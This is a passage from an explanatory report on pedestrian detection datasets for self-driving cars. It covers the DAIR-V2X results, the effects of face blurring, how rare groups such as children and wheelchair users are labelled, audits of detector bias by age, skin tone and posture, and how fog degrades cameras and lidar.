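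The 4.5 score for the car's camera depends on how accurately the model placed 3D boxes, so it is not the share of pedestrians the model noticed. The model worked from a single image, which contains no direct measurement of distance. It could detect a person and still place the box too far forward or back to count. For a pedestrian 30 metres away, an error of 36 centimetres is 1.2% of the distance. The much higher lidar scores suggest that distance was the main difficulty, though the paper does not test this by scoring the same detections in two dimensions.

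The same models scored higher on pedestrians with the roadside data than with the car's data, by 8 to 12 points for MVXNet. A better view from the pole could explain this, but the roadside lidar also has more than seven times as many beams, and the two parts of the dataset contain different scenes, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

From the easy to the hard difficulty level, MVXNet's pedestrian AP fell by 5.2 points in the car's data but only 1.4 in the roadside data, as one would expect if fewer people are hidden from a sensor on a pole. Its cyclist AP, however, fell by 5.1 points in the car's data and by 23 in the roadside data, from 54.1 to 31.1, so a raised sensor evidently does not make every vulnerable road user easier to detect.

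Researchers still use DAIR-V2X, and *ViCo3D* (2026) includes it among its tests of a new cooperative lidar detector. The 2022 pedestrian scores are better used as a baseline than as an estimate of what current models can do. In later car-only results on the cooperative benchmark, the same type of detector, PointPillars, scored almost 17 points higher than before.

### What the makers removed or restricted

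Before releasing DAIR-V2X, the team erased road names, map data and real positions. Coordinates are measured from a virtual origin instead of a place in Beijing. This protects location data but prevents users from linking a scene to the crash record of its intersection. V2X-Seq later restored maps of lanes, crossings and stop lines, with their coordinates shifted by a constant amount.

Access was also limited at first. Tsinghua AIR's *AIR Released DAIR-V2X* (2022) offered the download to users in China, and the project's code page limited unrestricted downloads to mainland China. The restriction seems to have eased since. A March 2025 copy of that page, kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms (2024), no longer includes this limit and links to the full dataset on Google Drive.

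The team also blurred faces, licence plates and road signs in the images. Klemp, Rösch and colleagues (2023) warn in *LDFA* that a model trained on blurred faces may learn that people have blurred faces, and then do worse on unblurred ones. This could make a camera-based detector less accurate, but the lidar data is unaffected.

Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, tested this on other datasets. They trained models on blurred images, tested them on the originals, and repeated each run three times. Blurring faces lowered the AP for outlining people from 32.0 to 31.7 on BDD100K and from 35.0 to 34.9 on Cityscapes. Blurring whole bodies lowered it to 0.5 on BDD100K and 2.1 on Cityscapes.

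Face blurring reduced detection accuracy much more on COCO, a collection of general photographs, where the AP for boxes around people fell from 55.7 to 50.3. Hukkelås and Lindseth suspect that the model had learned to treat the blur as a sign of a person. Their software found a face on 64% of the labelled people in COCO, compared with 25% in Cityscapes and 7% in BDD100K. Most people in the driving images were too far away or facing the wrong way, so blurring changed few of them.

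The small average loss on BDD100K is therefore weak evidence about people with clearly visible faces, who tend to be close to the car. A test with a sharper camera is more reassuring. In *Zenseact Open Dataset*, Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of detector on 8-megapixel images from 14 European countries and found no statistically significant loss from blurring with either. With one of them, Faster R-CNN, pedestrian AP on the original images was 22.2 after training on blurred images and 22.4 after training on unblurred ones.

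These experiments suggest that blurring does little harm to pedestrian detection in ordinary driving images. They did not include DAIR-V2X, but most people in its images are also far from the camera, so a large effect is unlikely. Blurring is a poor explanation for the camera model's score of 4.5, since that model also scored far below the lidar models on vehicles.

Blurring can do more harm when a model has to judge a pedestrian's posture or where they are looking. In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) ran a pose model on driving images before and after blurring people's heads. They took its predictions on the original images as the reference, so an AP of 100 would mean blurring changed nothing. The AP for body joints and facial points together was 54.1 on their own recordings and 39.9 on a public test set. For points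 on the head alone, it was 22.1 and 11.7. Replacing the heads with synthetic ones that faced the same way raised the full-body AP to 79.6 and 68.3. Their method blurs the whole head, so the loss from blurring only the face may be smaller.

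## Which kinds of people are rare or unlabelled?

A driving dataset can cover a group such as wheelchair users poorly in three ways. The cameras may never have passed one. Wheelchair users may appear in the images but share a broad label, such as "pedestrian", with everyone else. Or they may have their own label but only a handful of examples.

Developers can't train or test a detector on people who are missing from the recordings. When a dataset merges several kinds of people under one label, the detector still learns from their boxes, but developers can't measure its accuracy on each kind without relabelling the images. They can measure accuracy separately for a kind that has its own label but rarely appears, though the result may be based on too few people to be reliable.

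Label files alone don't show whether a group is missing from the images or merged into a broader class, so someone has to look at the pictures. Sometimes a group is left out deliberately. For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026), researchers collected photographs of wheelchairs and rejected 274 candidate images from the web, 116 of them because they showed children. A model trained on that collection will have few, if any, examples of children in wheelchairs to learn from.

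### Who has their own label

BDD100K has one class for pedestrians and one for riders. DAIR-V2X has one pedestrian class and several for people on cycles and other small vehicles. The Waymo Open Dataset has boxes for pedestrians and cyclists. Its most detailed image labels have 28 categories, listed in Waymo's *Perception* guide, but none for children, wheelchair users or road workers.

nuScenes is the exception. py123d, a software library for driving data, lists seven pedestrian labels for it: adult, child, construction worker, police officer, personal mobility, stroller and wheelchair. "Personal mobility" covers devices such as scooters and skateboards. nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 labelled images, uses the same scheme.

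| | BDD100K | DAIR-V2X | Waymo Open | nuScenes and nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | No own class | No own class | Pedestrian | Own class |
| Wheelchair user | No own class | No own class | No own class | Own class |
| Kick-scooter rider | No own class | No own class | Pedestrian | Personal mobility |
| Child in a stroller | No own class | No own class | Separate box from the adult | Stroller |
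| Road worker | No own class | No own class | Pedestrian | Construction worker |

The rules for applying a label can matter as much as its name. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reprints Waymo's instructions to annotators. A child in a stroller gets a separate box, but a small child in an adult's arms shares the adult's box and so isn't counted separately. People on kick scooters, segways and skateboards count as pedestrians, so the pedestrian label in Waymo's public data can't be used to learn the difference between them and people on foot. Waymo's driving software has to distinguish scooter and skateboard riders from people on foot, according to the company's *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), because they look similar but the riders can move much faster and change direction suddenly.

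Other datasets classify wheelchair users differently. *InfraParis* (2023) labels them as "riders", together with people on horses and in open-top cars. Only the "person" class has detection boxes, so wheelchair users have labelled pixels but no box. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a cooperative dataset, defines pedestrians as people travelling on foot, which leaves wheelchair users without an obvious class. Pedestrian scores from different datasets may therefore cover different kinds of people.

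Even nuScenes, which has detailed labels, drops most of that detail in its official detection challenge. The makers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which cut 23 classes to ten. According to the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), children, construction workers and police officers became "pedestrian", while wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices have no class. A model therefore gets no credit in the challenge for detecting a wheelchair user, and if it is also trained on only those ten classes, it learns to treat that person as background.

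*MicroVision* (2026), a dataset of pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders, also has no label in use for some rare groups. It excludes mopeds and large cargo cycles because they appeared too rarely in the recordings and would have unbalanced the classes.

Separating kinds of people that a dataset has grouped under one label is easier than adding kinds that are missing from its images, because it takes more labour but no new driving. For *CAR* (2021), annotators returned to images from Cityscapes and recorded details about each pedestrian, including whether the person was a child, a police officer or a construction worker, and whether they were using a wheelchair or another vehicle.

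### An audit of six datasets

Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, annotated the people in six datasets with details that most of the original labels leave out. Four were KITTI, CityPersons, BDD100K and nuImages. The others were EuroCity Persons, recorded in 31 European cities by day and night, and Tsinghua-Daimler, which mainly shows cyclists in Beijing. The study did not include DAIR-V2X or Waymo Open.

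The six datasets contain 507,049 labelled people with public annotations, but most are too small in the image for anyone to judge their age or skin tone. The team wanted to assess 90,000, but the minimum box area of 10,000 pixels used in earlier work on skin tone left fewer than 70,000. The team therefore lowered the minimum to 6,000 pixels (a box of about 55 by 110 pixels), which left 107,856 people.

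Five annotators first looked at 15 images from each dataset together on a shared screen, wrote their answers on paper, and then compared and discussed them. All five then labelled the same 5,400 or so people so that the team could measure how much they agreed. Only one annotator labelled each remaining person.

The annotators recorded each person's age group, sex, skin tone, means of transport and whether they were part of a group. They could answer "unknown" for everything except group membership. They marked someone as a child only if this was clear, up to about age 12, so teenagers mostly count as adults. "Dark skin" means types IV to VI on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step medical classification.

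| Dataset | Target number of people | Children | Wheelchair users | Personal mobility devices | Dark skin | Skin tone unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 1,000 | 2.71% | 0% | 0% | 2.06% | 6.95% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler | 6,000 | 0.32% | 0% | 0.12% | 0.68% | 48.12% |
| CityPersons | 6,000 | 2.34% | 0.05% | 0.28% | 3.06% | 15.54% |
| EuroCity Persons | 42,000 | 1.32% | 0.09% | 0.13% | 1.94% | 33.02% |
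| BDD100K | 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.08% | 0.14% | 11.84% | 28.81% |
| nuImages | 25,000 | 0.95% | 0.04% | 0.44% | 18.01% | 11.48% |

Multiplying the wheelchair shares by the target numbers gives roughly 60 wheelchair users among 90,000 people, including about 38 in EuroCity Persons and eight in BDD100K.

In BDD100K, 11,318 of the 109,777 labelled people, or about 10%, met the size requirement. The shares therefore describe the people who were largest in the image, mostly those near the car, and the make-up of the other 90% is unknown.

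The size rule also removes a larger share of children than of adults. A child 1.2 metres tall covers less than half the image area of a 1.8-metre adult at the same distance, so the child has to be a third closer to reach 6,000 pixels. If children and adults are equally spread over the space in front of the car, the audit could miss up to about half of the children it would have counted if they were adult-sized.

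The dataset's own labels allow a rough check. Katare, Solans Noguero and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Classes*, report 149,921 boxes for adults, 13,582 for construction workers, 2,281 for personal mobility and 1,934 for children. They attribute these counts to nuScenes, but the sum is within about 1% of the audit's total for nuImages, so the counts probably describe nuImages. Children make up 1.2% of these boxes, slightly more than the audit's 0.95%. A higher share is expected if the size rule removes children, though the geometry would allow a larger difference.

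### How far to trust the audit's labels

The annotators found some attributes much harder to judge than others. Two of them agreed on a person's sex 76% of the time and on skin tone 74%, compared with 95% for both age and means of transport.

The 95% for age is less impressive than it looks, because nearly everyone in the images is an adult. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

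kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. It is 0.84 for means of transport, 0.62 for sex and 0.49 for skin tone. For age it is only 0.42, because chance alone would produce 90.9% agreement.

All five annotators labelled 3,617 people as either male or female, and they were unanimous on 95% of them. Most disagreement about sex was therefore over whether the image was clear enough to judge. For skin tone, all five chose light or dark for 1,602 people but were unanimous on only 65% of them, so they often disagreed about the tone itself.

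The five disagreed about whether 50 of the 5,352 people were adults or children. If about 1% were children, there would be only 50 to 60 of them, about as many as the disputed cases. The audit's figures are good evidence that children are rare in these datasets, but not that the share in BDD100K is 0.94% rather than, say, 1.5%.

The "unknown" answers add uncertainty. In BDD100K, annotators could not determine the means of transport for 5.61% of people, about 70 times the share they identified as wheelchair users. Someone in a wheelchair behind a parked car could easily be in that group. Excluding people of unknown skin tone raises the share of people with dark skin in BDD100K from 11.8% to 17%, but this assumes that the excluded people resemble the rest, and many of them were probably in poor light.

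The figures for sex may contain a copying error, because the shares of women (28.43%) and of people of unknown sex (19.35%) are the same to two decimal places for BDD100K and Tsinghua-Daimler.

### What eight wheelchair users can show

Suppose a developer tests a detector on the 10,000 people from BDD100K, and it finds all eight wheelchair users. The measured miss rate is zero, but a fairly poor detector could also find eight out of eight by luck. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of missing none of *n* people is (1 − *m*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

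(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With eight people, the upper bound on the miss rate is 31%, so a detector that finds all eight could still miss almost one wheelchair user in three. A single miss would raise the bound to 47%.

| Group in BDD100K | Expected among 10,000 people | Upper bound on miss rate if the detector misses none |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 8 | 31% |
| Users of personal mobility devices | 14 | 19% |
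| Children | 94 | 3.1% |
| People with dark skin | 1,184 | 0.25% |

In practice, the test would be even weaker, because the eight come from the training and validation sets together, and the training set is seven times as large. On average, only one of them would be in the validation set, and finding that one person gives an upper bound of 95%.

To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users, a developer would need to test it on about 299 of them with no misses. At a wheelchair-user share of 0.08%, finding that many would take roughly 374,000 people who appear large enough in the images to assess. Only about one in ten of BDD100K's labelled people is that large, so a similar dataset would need some 3.6 million labelled people, 33 times as many as BDD100K has in its training and validation sets. If the detector missed one wheelchair user, the developer would need 473.

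The calculation assumes that the people are independent random draws from the population the detector will encounter. BDD100K comes fairly close, since each labelled frame is from a different clip, but in DAIR-V2X the same person can appear in many consecutive frames. If the detector finds that person in one frame, it will probably find them in the next, so all those boxes count for little more than one observation. The draws must also cover the right conditions, because results for eight people close to the camera in daylight are weak evidence of how well the detector will find someone far away at night.

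The same formula applies to the zeros in the audit. Finding no wheelchair users among 1,000 people in KITTI is compatible with a true share of up to 0.3%, almost four times the share in BDD100K. The result therefore doesn't show that KITTI has a smaller share of wheelchair users than BDD100K.

### Should a dataset mirror the street?

These numbers do not necessarily show a fault in the datasets. If wheelchair users are 0.08% of the people a car passes, a representative sample should contain 0.08%. A detector's score on such a sample estimates how often it will fail in ordinary driving, which a score on a dataset full of wheelchair users would not do. Training on an artificial mix might also make the detector find wheelchairs where there are none.

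The audit can't show whether each group's share of the datasets matches its share of people on the street. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe children, wheelchair users and users of personal mobility devices as "extremely underrepresented", but they compare groups within the datasets and have no count of the people on the streets where the cars drove. In *PMMA*, which presents a new dataset of people with mobility aids, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) call these people a small fraction of road users but give no figure. Census data would not replace street counts, because children and wheelchair users may spend less time than other people beside busy roads.

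Which people appear in a dataset probably depends a good deal on when and where the cars drive. In Katare and colleagues' counts, construction workers outnumber children seven to one. That ratio is quite plausible in a business district during school hours but unlikely on a residential street on a Saturday.

The mix of road users varies by place, so a dataset that matches one area perfectly may represent another poorly. Waymo's 2022 paper reports that its cars encountered scooter and skateboard riders eight to nine times as often in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in suburban Chandler, Arizona. Riders who were both within 3 metres and moving faster than 5 metres a second were 17 times as common.

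More fundamentally, even an accurate share can be too small. At 0.08%, wheelchair users make up one in every 1,250 examples of a person, so a detector can perform badly on all of them with almost no effect on its training error or overall score. If it misses 10% of other people and half of all wheelchair users, its overall miss rate is 10.03%, which is accurate as an average but reveals almost nothing about how well it detects wheelchair users.

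Developers can have both a realistic average and a usable score for each group if they keep the two measurements apart. They can estimate how common each group is from a representative sample, measure its miss rate on a test set with many more examples, and then combine the results:

overall miss rate = sum over all groups of (share on the street × miss rate for that group)

nuImages partly follows this logic. As Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, explain, the makers sampled about a quarter of the images uniformly to keep the dataset representative. They chose the other three quarters because an existing detector was uncertain about them, with a focus on rare classes such as bicycles, on bad weather and darkness, and on an even spread of places and times.

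The wheelchair share in nuImages was only 0.04%, half that of BDD100K, although with so few examples the difference could be due to chance. Choosing images by a detector's uncertainty may not help much with wheelchair users, because an image is less likely to be chosen if the detector confidently mistakes the wheelchair user for background.

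## Do detectors miss some pedestrians more than others?

Detectors do not necessarily miss the groups that are rare in a dataset, so researchers measure each group's miss rate separately. They run trained detectors on images labeled with each person's age, sex or skin tone, then compare the share of each group that the detectors miss. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors this way on 8,311 street images. The results below come from their later revision of the paper.

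Four of the detectors (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) find many kinds of object, and the other four (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet) find only pedestrians. The images came from CityPersons, BDD100K and EuroCity Persons, which the team split into a day set and a night set. Two annotators independently labelled age and sex, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. They considered only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, which gave them 19,524 adults and 591 children. Skin-tone labels covered 3,513 people, all in BDD100K. A detection counted if its IoU with the human-drawn box exceeded 0.5.

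The two annotators agreed on age far more closely than the five in the audit by Fernández Llorca and colleagues (a kappa of 0.83 to 0.93, compared with 0.42). But they labelled 2.9% of the people in BDD100K as children, three times the audit's share. The audit's stricter size rule could explain part of the difference, and the teams probably also drew the line between child and adult at different ages.

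The table shows the percentage of each group that each detector missed.

| Detector | Adults | Children | Men | Women | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 32.9 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
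| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 35.3 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 29.8 | 31.0 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Average | 23.8 | 43.9 | 20.3 | 21.5 | 30.2 | 29.7 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, by 20.1 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and test set. The average difference between women and men was 1.2 points, which was not significant.

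The age gap varies widely between detectors. Cascade R-CNN missed about one adult in 20 and one child in four, so it was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. PRNet was only 1.4 times as likely to miss a child as an adult, but it missed a larger share of adults than Cascade R-CNN missed of children.

Comparisons between detectors are less reliable than comparisons between groups of pedestrians for the same detector, because the miss rate depends on the confidence threshold. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on another set of images. ALFNet missed 7% of people with no confidence threshold, 34% with a threshold of 0.25, and 61% with a threshold of 0.75.

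### Day and night

Li and colleagues also compared average miss rates in daytime and night-time images.

| Group | Missed by day (%) | Missed at night (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Men | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Light skin | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Dark skin | 27.2 | 44.0 |

The main result for night is that detectors missed far more people of every age. The researchers also conclude that darkness increases the bias against children. The gap between the miss rates for children and adults does widen at night, from 22.5 to 25.5 points, but the ratio between them falls from 2.2 to 1.7 because the adult rate doubles. The night data also include only 71 children. For a single detector, the margin of error is therefore about 11 points either way, so the three-point widening could easily be chance.

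By day, the detectors missed women and men at almost the same rate. At night, all eight detectors missed women more often, and the difference was significant for six. The cause is unclear. Clothing, height and where people were walking could all contribute, and the comparison did not control for any of them.

In the EuroCity night set, the annotators could also judge the sex of only 61% of the people whose age they labelled. The rest were probably harder to see, which may be why the average miss rates for men and women are both lower than the rate for adults. If the annotators found one sex easier to recognise in poor light, the gap between men and women among all pedestrians at night could be larger or smaller than the one measured.

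Detectors missed more adults and more children in rain, but the age gap hardly changed, from 21.3 points in dry weather to 21.6 in rain. The rain figure appears to come from only 20 children. The age gap also showed no clear trend with image contrast, staying between 18 and 21 points at all three contrast levels.

### Is the cause size or training data?

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to size. They plotted the boxes and found that children's tended to be smaller than adults', and that the boxes of people the detectors missed tended to be smaller than those of people they detected. Size is therefore a likely cause, but the plots don't show how much of the gap it explains.

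Suppose a detector misses 10% of people who appear large in the image and 40% of those who appear small, regardless of age. If 40% of adults and 80% of children appear small, it will miss 22% of adults and 34% of children. The 12-point gap would come entirely from size in the image, and a child would be no harder to detect than an adult of the same height in pixels.

Comparing children and adults who appear the same size in the image would test whether detectors miss children more often because they look smaller. With Caltech's camera, a 1.2-metre child at 24 metres and a 1.8-metre adult at 36 metres are both about 50 pixels tall. If a detector misses the two equally often, size explains the gap, and a sharper camera would probably help more than extra pictures of children. If it still misses the child more often, body proportions, posture or a shortage of children in the training data become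 more plausible causes.

Matching people by distance instead would measure how much more likely a car is to miss a child than an adult standing in the same place. This gap includes the effect of size and is more relevant to safety. A detector could treat children and adults of equal pixel height identically and still detect a child in the road later than it would an adult.

The size-matched test needs no new recordings, because Li and colleagues released their labels and every box has a height. Dividing the 591 children into five bands by box height would leave about 118 in each, with a margin of error of roughly 9 points for a single detector. That is precise enough to show whether most of a 20-point gap disappears. Matching by distance is harder because BDD100K has no distance measurements.

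Detectors still miss children more often than adults when distant people are excluded. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, examined 33 older methods on people who were close to the camera and at most partly hidden. On average, the methods missed children 1.3 times as often as adults, and the best 24 all missed children more often. But only about 41 of the 589 people (7%) were children, and every method was tested on the same ones, so a few who were unusually hard to detect could have affected every result. The photographs also came from INRIA, a collection of urban scenes not taken from cars. Children close to the camera can still appear shorter in the image than adults, so size could still explain some of the gap.

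Brandão suggests two further causes. Children run, play and bend down more than adults, so their outlines vary more. Children were also rare in the data, and the best methods may have adapted too closely to adults.

A shortage of children in BDD100K can explain a detector's errors only if the detector was trained on BDD100K. The general detectors Li and colleagues used come from the MMDetection toolkit, whose standard models are trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used the common versions of ALFNet, CSP and MGAN, which are trained on CityPersons. These seven detectors were therefore probably tested on BDD100K but not trained on it.

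The general detectors have a larger age gap than the pedestrian detectors, at 21 to 30 points compared with 13 to 17. If rarity were the main cause, their gap should be smaller, since COCO's photographs of families and sports probably contain a larger share of children than street recordings do. This is only weak evidence against the rarity explanation, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

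The kind of training data seems to affect who gets missed. The people with skin-tone labels are among the largest in BDD100K, so they should be easy to find, and the general detectors missed only 3% to 8% of them. The pedestrian detectors missed 43% to 65%, more than they missed among adults overall. Size can't explain that, but the change from German streets to American dashcam footage might. Label differences may also contribute, because CityPersons boxes have a fixed shape, while BDD100K's person boxes often include an umbrella or suitcase. A detector could therefore find someone but draw a box that doesn't overlap the labeled one enough to count.

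The night results show a similar pattern. CityPersons contains only daytime images. ALFNet's miss rate for adults rose from 27% by day to 65% at night, while Faster R-CNN's rose from 4.5% to 7.3%. Again, the detectors differ in more than their training data.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the small number of children distorted their results. They repeated the comparison with random samples of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults, and the age gap stayed about the same. The gap therefore doesn't depend on having 33 times as many adults as children in the test. Because the detectors were the same every time, this check doesn't show whether an imbalance in the training data caused the gap.

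### What a study of posture adds

Khoshkdahan and colleagues provide better evidence on size and training data, though they studied posture rather than age. They ran eight detectors, including versions of the 2025 model YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons, all more than 60 pixels tall. Human annotators had already marked each person's joints, so software could work out whether the legs were together, the elbows bent or the body turned sideways.

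At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight, closely aligned legs than for people with bent or spread legs. It was 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for those with bent elbows. People seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than people facing away.

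The team then repeated the analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, about half the sample. None of the gaps between groups changed direction, and most changed by about a point or less. Repeating this check for children would be informative.

The detectors missed a larger share of people with straight elbows than of people with bent ones. Rarity doesn't explain this, because straight elbows were three times as common in these images and are presumably also more common in the training data. One possible reason is that a person standing upright with arms down has a narrow, simple outline that is easy to confuse with a post.

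Hiding the lower body raised the miss rate far more than hiding the head did. The miss rate was 21.1 points higher on average when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for an eye, ear or the nose. A parked car hides the legs first, and it hides more of a child than of an adult.

The study also tested the effect of changing the training data while keeping the same type of network. The team took the small version of YOLOv12, trained on COCO, and gave it another 25 rounds of training on CityPersons. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the gap for aligned legs fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5. The additional training images therefore changed which pedestrians the detector tended to miss.

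An equivalent experiment for age would train the same detector twice, once with many children in the training set and once with few, then test both versions on children and adults matched for height in pixels. Detectors that find objects from a text description would need a further test because their results also depend on the wording. In the experiment by Griffin and colleagues, some of these detectors drew no boxes for the word "rider".

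### The dispute over skin tone

The debate about skin tone began with BDD100K. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, labelled people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels as lighter-skinned (Fitzpatrick types I to III) or darker-skinned (types IV to VI). They tested detectors on the validation set, which had 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. The table shows the average AP of eight detectors trained on COCO.

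| IoU required | AP, lighter skin | AP, darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| 0.75 | 67.1 | 55.9 |

The groups scored almost the same under the usual overlap rule, and the 11-point gap appeared only when the box had to fit tightly. A box with an IoU of 0.6, for example, counts as a detection under the usual rule but not under the stricter one. The detectors were about equally good at finding people in both groups but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people, which could affect a car's estimate of where a person is.

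Wilson and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap. When they removed partly hidden people, a gap of 12.5 points remained at the stricter threshold, and a gap also remained when they used only daytime images. At night the gap reversed, with an AP of 53.2 for the darker-skinned group and 41.7 for the lighter-skinned group, but the night test included only 15 darker-skinned people. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite the study as finding lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light, which is the opposite of its night result.

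The training set had about 3.5 times as many labelled lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so Wilson and colleagues tested whether this imbalance caused the gap in average precision (AP). They trained Faster R-CNN on BDD100K and gave errors on darker-skinned people more weight. Tripling the weight raised AP from 53.5 to 58.3 for the darker-skinned group, but also from 59.8 to 63.4 for the lighter-skinned group, so the gap fell only from 6.3 to 5.1 points. The groups' unequal weight in training therefore explains little of the gap, although reweighting can't add the variety that data on more darker-skinned people would.

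The sample is too small to establish the size of the gap. The team estimates that a single detector's AP for the darker-skinned group could be wrong by 17 points. Confirming a gap of 5 points would require about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. All eight detectors showed the same pattern at the stricter threshold, but they were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with eight separate samples.

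In 2023, news coverage of the first version of Li and colleagues' study reported that detection accuracy was 7.5 points lower for dark-skinned pedestrians than for light-skinned ones. In the revised paper, detectors miss light-skinned people slightly more often, by an average of 0.44 points. The reason for the change is unclear, but the detectors, the people or the scoring must have changed. Averaging the revised results differently could not produce a 7.5-point gap, because no detector in them has an overall gap larger than 3.9 points in either direction.

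Even the revised average is misleading because it combines opposite results. The four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by an average of 2.5 points. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people more often, and the average difference across all four was 1.6 points. Only three of the eight differences were statistically significant, and in all three the detector missed light-skinned people more often. At night, the general detectors' results for dark-skinned people correspond to three to six misses among 119 people.

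The two studies agree more than their headline results imply. Li and colleagues' revised paper has 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned people, the same numbers that Wilson and colleagues labelled in BDD100K's training set, and it requires an IoU above 0.5 for a detection to count. Wilson and colleagues also found almost no gap at that threshold. Li and colleagues did not test tightly fitting boxes, so their revised result doesn't contradict what Wilson and colleagues found for those.

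### Predicting where a person will walk

After a car detects a pedestrian, its software has to predict where that person will go. In *Mitigating out-of-distribution Challenges*, Xu and Wang (2025) compared these predictions for children up to 14, adults, and people aged 65 or older. They used three datasets recorded from cars, JAAD (mostly from Ukraine), PIE (Toronto) and TITAN (Tokyo). The models received half a second of a person's movement and predicted the next 1.5 seconds. They scored the predictions by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual bounding-box coordinates.

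The model BiTraP-D had a higher error for children than for adults on all three datasets, by 23% on JAAD, 217% on PIE and 25% on TITAN. For another model, SGNet, the error on PIE was 254% higher for children and 42% higher for older people. These errors are squared, which exaggerates the differences. A squared error 217% higher means the predictions are off by about 1.8 times as many pixels.

The results for children are also uncertain. Children make up 0.9% of the 1,835 pedestrians in PIE, or about 17. Most errors were below 3,000 but a few approached 100,000, so one or two badly predicted children could account for much of the 217%. Xu and Wang also compared the ranks of the errors, a test less sensitive to extreme values, and often found no significant difference between children and adults on PIE and TITAN.

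The evidence for older people is stronger on PIE and TITAN, where this test found significant differences for every model. The p-values for BiTraP-D were below 10⁻¹⁵, but they probably overstate the certainty because the team cut each person's path into overlapping two-second pieces, so many data points come from the same person.

On JAAD, all the models predicted older people's movements better than those of other adults. Xu and Wang suspected that incomplete age labels were responsible and retrained the models using only people with age labels. The result stayed the same, and they attribute it mainly to chance.

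Size in the image may affect these comparisons too, but here larger pedestrians would tend to have larger errors, whereas in detection they are easier to find. The error is measured in pixels, and a person near the camera moves across more of the image than someone far away who takes the same step. If the children in a dataset tend to be closer to the car than the adults, the errors for children will be larger even if the model predicts their movement in metres equally well.

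## How well are night, rain, fog and snow covered?

In Li and colleagues' tests, detectors missed 19% of adults by day and 38% at night. A shortage of night images in the training data could explain the rise, but darkness also removes information from the image that more training can't recover. Either problem could also affect detection in rain, fog and snow.

### What each condition does to a sensor

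An ordinary camera records reflected light, so in the dark it must either use a longer exposure, which blurs a moving person, or amplify a weak signal, which adds noise. Lidar sends out its own light, and a thermal camera records the heat a body gives off, so darkness has little effect on either.

Fog scatters light on its way to the camera and adds a grey haze of its own. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, simulate this with a standard optical formula called Koschmieder's law:

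observed brightness = true brightness × t + fog brightness × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here *d* is the distance to the object, β is the density of the fog, and *t* is the share of the object's light that gets through. If visibility means the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. An adult 36 metres away keeps about 34% of their contrast when visibility is 100 metres, and 12% when it is 50 metres.

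A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so if fog scatters laser light about as strongly as visible light, those shares fall to roughly 12% and 1%. The droplets also reflect some of the pulse, so the sensor may record a patch of fog instead of the person behind it. Mohamed and Huang's simulation calculates both reflections and keeps the stronger one.

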